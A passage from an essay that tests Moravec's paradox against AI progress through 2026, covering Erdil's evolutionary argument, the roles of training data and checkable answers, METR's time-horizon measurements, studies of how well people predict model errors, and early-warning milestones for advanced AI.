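Moravec thought the speed of AI progress depended on computing power, and he estimated how much a machine would need to match the brain. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision software needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup>. He expected home computers to reach that figure before 2030. The fastest graphics cards for home computers already do about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, so this forecast was good.

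His dates for robots were much worse. In 1999 he expected that by 2010 robots with minds like a lizard's would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, and that by 2040 robots would match the human intellect. Less than a year later, Moravec (2000), in *Robots*, moved the lizard-like robots to after 2010, perhaps around 2020. He expected robots comparable to larger mammals around 2030, and the automation of every human task by mid-century. He expected robot vacuum cleaners around 2005, which was slightly too cautious, since the Roomba went on sale in 2002. But robots still could not take out the garbage when Epoch AI reviewed them in February 2026.

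Moravec also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skill once computers had enough power to match the whole brain. Researchers would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. Computers now have roughly the power he estimated, and robots still can't run a household. This is weak evidence of a missing ability, because the hardware has been affordable for only a few years and robots are improving quickly. It is better evidence that computing power alone doesn't determine when robots will master a skill.

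AI has not advanced in exactly the order Moravec's map implied either. He put social interaction on a peak, but language models could pass for human in text conversations in 2025, more than a year before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Moravec, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on track but had not expected neural networks to pass for human so soon. He had imagined advanced AI as a set of modules programmed by people, not as networks that develop their abilities from data.

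### Erdil's version

A brain cannot simply inherit a billion years of experience, because genes have too little room to store it. Moravec had noticed the shortage of space in 1998, and Erdil built his 2024 version of the theory around it:

1. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, a record of them would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes.)
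2. Genes therefore can't specify the strength of every connection. They can specify the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest.
3. The brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, and a person lives for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds before the age of 30. That makes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total. The leading AI systems already use more computing than this and far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better methods of learning.
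4. Natural selection improved those methods most for skills that are old and that strongly affect survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage while everyone else is bad at it.
5. People differ little in skills that selection has improved for so long. We judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best people are ahead of the rest, so we think of these skills as easy.

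Erdil predicts from this that the more the best people at a task outperform the median person with equal training, the sooner AI should automate it. He calls this one signal among many, and Schaal later used it in his index of jobs.

The argument about the genome is strong, but the gap between people is a poor guide to the age of a skill. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues had surgeons rate videos of 20 of their peers performing gastric bypass operations. Patients of the lowest-rated quarter had complications 14.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter. Some of that gap may come from training, but Erdil's signal still seems to place surgery among the skills automated early. He placed it late because it demands dexterity. The gap is small for reading print, since nearly all literate adults can recognise printed letters accurately, but writing is only a few thousand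 years old and good programs for reading print appeared by the end of the 1980s.

### How has Erdil's list held up?

Besides software, mathematics and science, Erdil's early list included writing novels, composing music and making digital art. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons were on his late list.

Two years later, the outline looks right. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and can write very large programs, though nobody has shown that it can write a first-rate novel. No robot appears to be close to doing a plumber's or a mechanic's job. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) observed in September that people could see AI's progress in knowledge work for themselves, whereas robots were mostly still in test facilities and demonstration videos. Robotic surgery has advanced further than that suggests. In July 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a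 robot had done the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human help, though the organs were not in living animals and so did not bleed.

However, the list is weak evidence for the evolutionary theory. By December 2024, models were already good at programming and competition mathematics, and robots were already behind, so someone who merely extended those trends would have written much the same list. Other explanations also lead to the same list.

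### Training data and checkable answers

Perhaps machines do best at whatever offers the most examples to learn from. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) writes that a key ingredient of AI's success is that models have absorbed all past work in mathematics, which no human mathematician can do. Nobody has a comparable record of how people move their hands when they fold shirts. Erdil accepts data as a second factor alongside evolution.

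Tasks also tend to be easier for AI when a computer can check the answer, because a system can then make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that pass, without waiting for a person to judge them. This works for chess, for code that comes with good tests, and for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan suggests that AI can't become as good at legal reasoning as at chess because it can't get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2025) found language models much more useful when he could easily verify their output, such as by running code, than when verification was hard, such as when judging mathematical statements.

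Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noticed a related pattern in August. Models' most famous solutions were almost all counterexamples. A solver can disprove a claim about every object of some kind by finding one object for which it fails, and The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* says the solver may keep guessing until it has one. One of the problems that models solved this way was the Jacobian conjecture. A counterexample to it is a list of polynomials, which a computer can check by calculating a determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

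Gowers added that models could also find difficult proofs, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon confirmed this. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, so a computer can check it just as it could check a counterexample.

Plumbing and algebra can't tell us which explanation is best, because all of them put algebra first. These tasks are more useful:

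| Task | Evolutionary age implies | Amount of data implies | Ease of checking implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name objects in photographs | Late | Early, once the web supplied the pictures | Early, because people had labelled them | Programs did better than Karpathy on ImageNet by 2015 |
| Run on two legs | Late | Early, because simulated robots can practise endlessly | Early, because a program can detect a fall | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 |
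| Chat in text | Early | Early | Late, because no program can reliably grade a reply | Models passed for human by 2025 |
| Play chess without studying human games | Early | Late | Early, because the rules decide who won | DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing itself in 2017 |

Object recognition is the clearest case against the evolutionary explanation. Sight is ancient and vital, yet machines were good at naming objects years before they could write useful programs or solve Olympiad problems. Running also fits the explanation poorly. Animals have moved on legs for far longer than primates have had skilful hands, but robots can outrun people and are still slow at folding clothes.

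Erdil could correctly reply that the brain still has the better method, since a network needed a million labelled photographs to learn what a child learns from far fewer. But this means we can estimate from a skill's age how much data a machine may need, not how long engineers will take to collect it.

Neither human examples nor automatic checks explain every case alone. Models learned to chat mainly from examples, with no automatic check on whether a reply was good, while AlphaZero learned chess with an automatic check and no human examples. Plenty of either seems to be enough, and housework has offered little of either. The weakness of both explanations is that they are easiest to apply in hindsight. In 2005 an observer could have said that object recognition lacked enough data, and would have been right until researchers built ImageNet.

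### "Easy things are easy"

In 2021 Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. One of her examples was Herbert Simon's claim that everything of interest in the mind takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. Another was AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 claim that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. When DeepMind researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging and noted that charades was far beyond any machine.

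Mitchell was criticising optimists, but the reassurance argument makes the same mistake of ranking tasks by human effort. This leads optimists to conclude from a program's win at Go that folding shirts must be nearly solved, and sceptics to conclude from a robot dropping a shirt that mathematics must be safe from AI. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called mathematics "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That may well be true for people, but Moravec's map put theorem proving in the foothills, below the tasks he considered hardest for machines.

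Assuming the opposite of the fallacy, that what is easy for people is hard for machines, would also be a mistake. The year before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, along with making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded sidewalk.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. Testing it would mean rating a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. The difficulty is choosing the sample. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers handle them daily without comment. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, and serious researchers mostly ignore them. AI researchers discuss the remaining tasks, which are easy for people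 and hard for AI, or the reverse. He concludes that the paradox describes what the field finds interesting and has no predictive power.

Memory alone can produce the same effect. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up the pieces makes a good story, so it is easier to remember than the fact that a calculator and a child can both add two and three.

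The scores below are invented but roughly realistic, and they illustrate how strong the effect can be. Each pair gives the difficulty for people first and for machines second, on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 10 (beyond anyone so far).

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Easy for both | Judge a photograph's brightness (1, 1); play tic-tac-toe (2, 1); add two single-digit numbers (1, 1) |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | Load a strange dishwasher (2, 8); cook in a strange kitchen (3, 9); take out the rubbish (1, 8) |
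| Hard for people, easy for machines | Multiply ten-digit numbers (8, 1); beat the world chess champion (10, 2); find a phrase in a million pages (9, 1) |
| Hard for both | Predict next month's share prices (10, 10); pick next year's hit songs (9, 9); read an undeciphered ancient script (10, 9) |

The correlation between the two difficulties is

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*h* − *h̄*)<sup>2</sup> × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)<sup>2</sup>]

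where *h* is the difficulty for people, *m* is the difficulty for machines, and a bar marks the average. For all twelve tasks, *r* = 33/√(183 × 180) ≈ 0.18, a slight positive relation. Without the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, six are left, and *r* = −71.5/√(77.5 × 74.8) ≈ −0.94. The order now looks almost perfectly reversed, although no score has changed.

The example also shows why it is hard to state the true correlation. If we add six more tasks with the same scores as the six boring ones, *r* rises to 0.48. There is no natural limit to the number of boring tasks, so the correlation depends on which tasks we count, and that depends on why we are asking.

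Narayanan's objection is a good reason to doubt that machines reverse the human order of difficulty, but it does not support the assumption that they follow it. If they did, the two middle rows of the table would be nearly empty, yet those rows contain tasks that researchers have spent decades on.

### Reversed, unrelated or loosely related?

The claim that the order of difficulty for machines is the reverse of the order for people differs from the claim that the two orders are unrelated, though people often treat them as the same. If the order were reversed, a robot's failure to load a dishwasher would be a reason to expect machines to do advanced mathematics first. If the orders were unrelated, the failure would not be evidence about mathematics either way. It would be reassuring only if tasks that are harder for people had a strong tendency to be harder for machines too.

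Erdil rejects the idea that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so their difficulties should go together, and that the odd priorities of natural selection obscure the relation. Several recent tests support him, at least for tasks that fit on a screen. (The surveys of AI researchers can't settle this, because they compared the real order with the order that experts expected.)

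*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with GPT, Claude and Gemini models on five kinds of puzzle, including mazes, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Within each kind, the puzzles that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Correlations between the models were about the same (0.60 to 0.72). The results varied by puzzle, and for GPT on Sudoku the correlation with people was only 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

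Vatter, a mathematics professor, points out in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that the two gold-medal models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad solved the five easier problems and failed the sixth, which almost every human contestant also failed. But he finds that models which can solve problems requiring years of study often fail at basic logic, something he does not see in his students.

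Other tests show where human and machine difficulty differ. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave models six tasks designed for children and found a positive relation overall between what people and models find hard, which tended to be stronger for better models. Yet the models were very weak at mental rotation and, compared with people, relatively better at fractions than at addition. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, 76.3% of the tasks rated hard for people were also hard for the agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks rated easy. *CogToM* (2026), which tests reasoning about other people's minds, found that models mostly did well where human experts agreed on the answers, except on a set of perception tasks where the experts agreed every time and the models scored below 30%.

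So for work on a screen, tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for models too. The match is closest among tasks of one kind, which may be because the same things make them harder for both. A bigger maze, for example, has more turns to keep track of. If a model fails an easy maze, it is reasonable to expect it to fail a harder one. Failing to wash dishes is much weaker evidence that a machine will fail to prove theorems, and none of these tests included a physical task, where what people and machines find hard differs most.

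### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. He thinks reasoning programs do well only in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. In January 2026 he wrote that superhuman AI reasoning was a myth, and that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". He suspected that abstract reasoning might not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities of animal brains.

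Results in mathematics have since counted against the idea of a myth. In August Gowers argued that models could not yet be better than people at every part of the subject, because if they were, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, reports that about two months later OpenAI released more than 300 results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. The organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day.

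Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that for decades beforehand people had named proving the hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Nobody can say, then, that AI picked the problem because it was easy for machines. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

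Narayanan's narrower claim still holds, because a proof has fixed rules and an exact check, which makes it more like chess than law. But the distinction between closed and open domains is less reassuring than it was in January. A computer could never have found this proof by trying every sequence of steps, so a closed domain can still require a great deal of judgment about where to look. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research.

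The proofs don't test whether AI can choose problems. Frank notes that, for the earlier results, people gave the machines both the problems and the history of attempts to solve them. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that a machine can't decide what matters to people. That is a claim about whose values should count, not about a task a machine could fail. Posing new questions that mathematicians find worth pursuing is an ability, but proving a conjecture from 1859 doesn't test it.

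The Riemann proof hasn't yet given people much understanding either. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages, most of them probably unnecessary according to Alpöge. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) had argued in September that understanding is the main purpose of academic mathematics, and that without it people can't work out which questions they need answered.

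The experimental sciences pose a further obstacle because reasoning alone can't check their answers. Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify a proof overnight, but a biologist with a theory about a disease has to grow cells or treat patients, wait months, and then interpret an ambiguous result.

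## What predicts machine difficulty better than intuition?

One of Mitchell's examples of a fallacy was Andrew Ng's rule that AI could soon automate almost any mental task people do in under a second. The rule replaces a vague sense of difficulty with something anyone can measure, which is how long a person takes. Ng, who had led Google's deep learning group and then ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote it for executives. His examples in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016) were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts.

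Ng's rule reverses Moravec's order. People recognise a face in a fraction of a second, so Ng expected machines to do it early. Moravec thought this ease came from a billion years of evolution, which machines would struggle to match. Ng was right that machines would learn to name objects early, but Moravec was right that they would struggle to handle them. Ng's rule doesn't cover handling objects because it applies only to mental tasks. Ng also said the rule depended on having enough data. A program that tags photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and speech recognition needed tens of thousands of hours of recordings.

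Even for mental tasks, the rule overestimated what AI could do. People can see at a glance whether two circles overlap, but eight years later leading models still averaged under 60% on a set of such tasks. The rule also doesn't cover tasks that take longer than a second, and a reader could easily take this to mean that AI can't do them. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) notes that Ng's table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

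Ng's idea can be checked against recent measurements. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them time to think. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how models did on 43 benchmarks when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 got half the questions right when the questions were ones that take people about three minutes, and the question length at which frontier models get half right had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Halving three minutes seven times gives about 1.4 seconds for 2019, so Ng's one second was about right for that period, but models have since passed it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that this newer model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard questions for a reliable estimate.

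### Timing people instead of guessing

The evaluation group METR uses human time more systematically. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the method works in four steps:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate.
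2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program checks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub>*t*. A larger *α* means a more capable agent, and a larger *β* means that its success falls faster as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives an even chance, which is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>.

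Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, meaning it succeeds at half of tasks that long, and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. It would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only when tasks were as short as half an hour, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether anyone can rely on the agent.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The chance of success also varies widely among tasks near the horizon. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length made those tasks easy or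 hard for it.

### How much does human time explain?

In software work, the time a task takes a human expert predicts much of its difficulty for AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) called expert time "strongly predictive" of success. Models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. In the accompanying paper, Thomas Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks.

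Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart.

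Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relation between the two in understanding videos, and another study that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. There is similar evidence within software from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a test made of real freelance programming jobs. According to METR (2026), the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success.

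Horizons also differ between fields. METR found them about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models process images poorly. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Visual computer use may still reach software's current horizons quickly. The gap of 40 to 100 times equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which is a lag of about two years if horizons in both fields double every four months.

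For forecasters, the practical lesson is to use human time to compare tasks within one field, not across fields.

### The 2026 figures

The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates for o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Nguyen and Fithian give the one for GPT-4. The latest figure comes from a METR update published on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

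| Model | Released | 50% time horizon on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours, on a later set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

Faisal reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of its tasks were that long, and in May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

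METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from everyday work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of agents inside the company, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of what METR measured. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

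In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal figures at 80% success with horizons he estimated for the same models from METR's chart and a separate capability index. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison depends on converting one measure into another, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. But METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can mark them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

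METR's chart applies the same measure to successive models and shows fast progress. It is better evidence about the pace of progress than any list of things AI still gets wrong, though a time horizon of a week does not mean that a model can replace someone for a week.

### Can people tell which questions a model will get wrong?

Most people who use AI judge what a model can do from experience, without ever seeing a time horizon. Several experiments have tested how accurate those judgments are.

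In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reorganising information. They also asked people to rate how hard the questions were and compared the ratings with the models' mistakes. The ratings helped predict mistakes, since models failed more often on questions that people found harder. But the researchers found no level of difficulty at which people could safely stop checking the models' answers. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones.

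The newer models also declined fewer questions, so they gave confident wrong answers more often where older ones had avoided the question. People who checked the answers accepted wrong ones as right roughly 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the task. The models are now old, but the experiment shows why a model's correct answer to a hard question is weak evidence that it will answer easy ones correctly.

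In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan examined that inference by showing participants how a person or a model had answered one question, then asking them to estimate whether the same person or model would answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 of these judgments across 79 subjects and tasks. Participants were much better at predicting people than at predicting models. Someone who solves a college physics problem can probably do simple arithmetic, and participants applied the same logic to models.

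The researchers then calculated what would happen if people used a model only where they expected it to succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one, because its good answers led people to trust it with questions it got wrong, while the smaller model's failures had discouraged them from relying on it. People who see a model fail at an easy question and take reassurance from it use the same logic but make the opposite error, wrongly concluding that the model can't do anything harder.

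Asking a model how hard a question is does not give a reliable answer, either for students or for the model itself. In December 2025 Ming Li and colleagues had more than 20 models estimate how hard exam questions were for students. Larger models were not reliably better at estimating this, and the models tended to agree with one another more than with the students' results. They were also poor at predicting their own mistakes.

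A more promising approach is to describe what a question demands rather than give it a single difficulty score. In 2025 Zhou and a larger group had GPT-4o follow written instructions to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, most of them running from 0 to 5. The scales covered demands such as attention, spatial reasoning, subject knowledge and understanding other people's minds, as well as how unusual the question was. The researchers then measured how well 15 models handled each demand and used the results to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. For GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the predictions were right about 88% of the time.

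That figure overstates the profiles' predictive skill, because always predicting success would be right whenever the model answered correctly. But the profiles also beat other methods on kinds of task left out of the training, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. They can explain why a model answers a question about quantum mechanics and then miscounts the letters in a word, because the first task demands knowledge and the second demands close attention. All the questions were text, so forecasters can't use these profiles to predict when a robot will be able to fold a shirt.

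### Following a trend or reasoning from causes

One way to forecast years ahead is to extend a trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that one would overtake the world champion in 1997. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites reviews which found that quantitative technology forecasts generally did better than qualitative ones, and that AI forecasts based on a model did better than those based on intuition.

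Even a forecast based on a good trend can be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used METR's data to predict the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. In November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week, which was at the top of her range.

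The trend also has a measurement problem. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, nobody can strictly say whether progress is exponential. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found illustrates this difficulty.

Erdil raises a more basic objection, which is that there is no trend to extend if AI cannot do a task at all. In March 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 were under 1%, which gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate. Eight months later, models scored 70% or more. Erdil argues that extrapolators tend to imagine a better version of today's AI. In the late 2010s they expected better prediction software, and later better chatbots. His example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years.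 Acemoglu started from the tasks that language models could already speed up.

(One of his examples is unfair. He quotes Frey and Osborne as tying automation to explicit rules, but they went on to argue that machine learning had loosened that limit.)

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil suggests asking how much computing power they need, how much data exists to learn from, and how easily a system can get feedback. The human brain is an example of what is sufficient. As in his 2024 essay, Erdil concludes that developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, its data, but lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

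Erdil then estimates the chance that developers will find such a method by 2030. Evolution cannot have used more than about 10<sup>45</sup> operations to find the brain's method, and AI developers have so far used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup>. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between those figures. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. He halves the higher figure to allow for mistakes in the model, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing.

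The result depends heavily on that assumption. If evolution's search was very wasteful and 10<sup>35</sup> operations would be enough, the same calculation gives 33% to 60%. No evidence favours one upper limit over the other. The method suggests which tasks should come early, but it gives no date for any of them.

The availability of feedback has the best support as a predictor of machine difficulty. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up in the same way.

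Neither method relies on how easy a task feels to a person. The trend is usually the better guide for the next year or two if AI already succeeds at the task some of the time. If AI always fails, Erdil's questions at least show what is missing and whether anyone is likely to supply it soon.

### Milestones chosen in advance

A third option is to name in advance an achievement that would be a warning. In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers at a conference for the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident AI would not manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas.

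Both answers held through the deadline, but the second only narrowly. A program reached 90% about a year after the deadline, while robots still can't reliably do the dishes nine years later. Yudkowsky cared more about the silence. He thought it showed that researchers who confidently put advanced AI decades away had no detailed idea of what would be possible in two years, and were judging how far off it was by how hard the problem felt with the tools they had.

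His question is useful because it asks for both a task and a date, so a wrong answer soon becomes obvious. But choosing the "least impressive" task still relies on a human ranking. From an answer about dishes, a forecaster can learn what the respondent thinks of robots but nothing about theorem proving, so it would be better to ask the question separately for each field.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a different kind of warning in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Miners once carried canaries because the birds collapsed before the air became deadly to people. Etzioni wanted similar signs that machines far more intelligent than people might be on the way, and he expected them to leave ample time to prepare. His canaries included these three:

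| Canary | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Partly: driverless taxis carry passengers in limited areas, with remote help |
| AI doctors | Partly: AI is very good at diagnosing written cases, but no system does a doctor's whole job |
| AI that formulates learning problems for itself | Unclear: agents run experiments, but people still choose most of the questions |

AI has improved quickly at diagnosis. In 2025 Microsoft reported that its system had solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors working without books or colleagues averaged 20%. Etzioni did not say how well a machine had to diagnose before its performance counted as a warning sign, so two people could look at the same results in 2026 and disagree about whether to worry.

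In 2020 he took the canaries' survival as a sign that superhuman AI was not close. He based this reassurance partly on an everyday task, driving. Nobody can score his conclusion until such AI arrives or clearly fails to. But AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any of the three canaries had clearly died, so a government that watched only them would have missed one of the largest advances in the field.

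In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone tried to make the choice of canaries, or early warning signs, more rigorous. Their method starts with an outcome that people want to be warned about, such as a dangerous capability. Experts list the abilities that AI would need first, then draw a map with an arrow from each ability to those that depend on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary because many others may follow quickly once AI has it. They illustrated the method with harmful uses of language models, such as manipulating voters, and with AI that matches people's general abilities. In the second map, one of the best-connected abilities was flexible memory, which means storing knowledge and retrieving it when a new situation requires it.

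On such a map, an everyday task matters only if an arrow leads from it to the capability in question. LeCun would draw an arrow from understanding the physical world to serious reasoning, Erdil would leave it out, and both would have to say which intermediate ability the dependence goes through. The arrows are still expert opinion, which has been wrong about such dependences before. A map of Dreyfus's 1965 argument would have had an arrow from pattern recognition to progress in chess, and Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would have been a reason to remove it.

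## What do everyday failures say about dangerous capabilities?

LeCun's May 2024 remark about the house cat was a reply to Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI, where he had helped lead work on controlling future AI. Leike had warned that people urgently needed to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In his full post, LeCun wrote that feeling such urgency before anyone had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a cat revealed "an extremely distorted view of reality".

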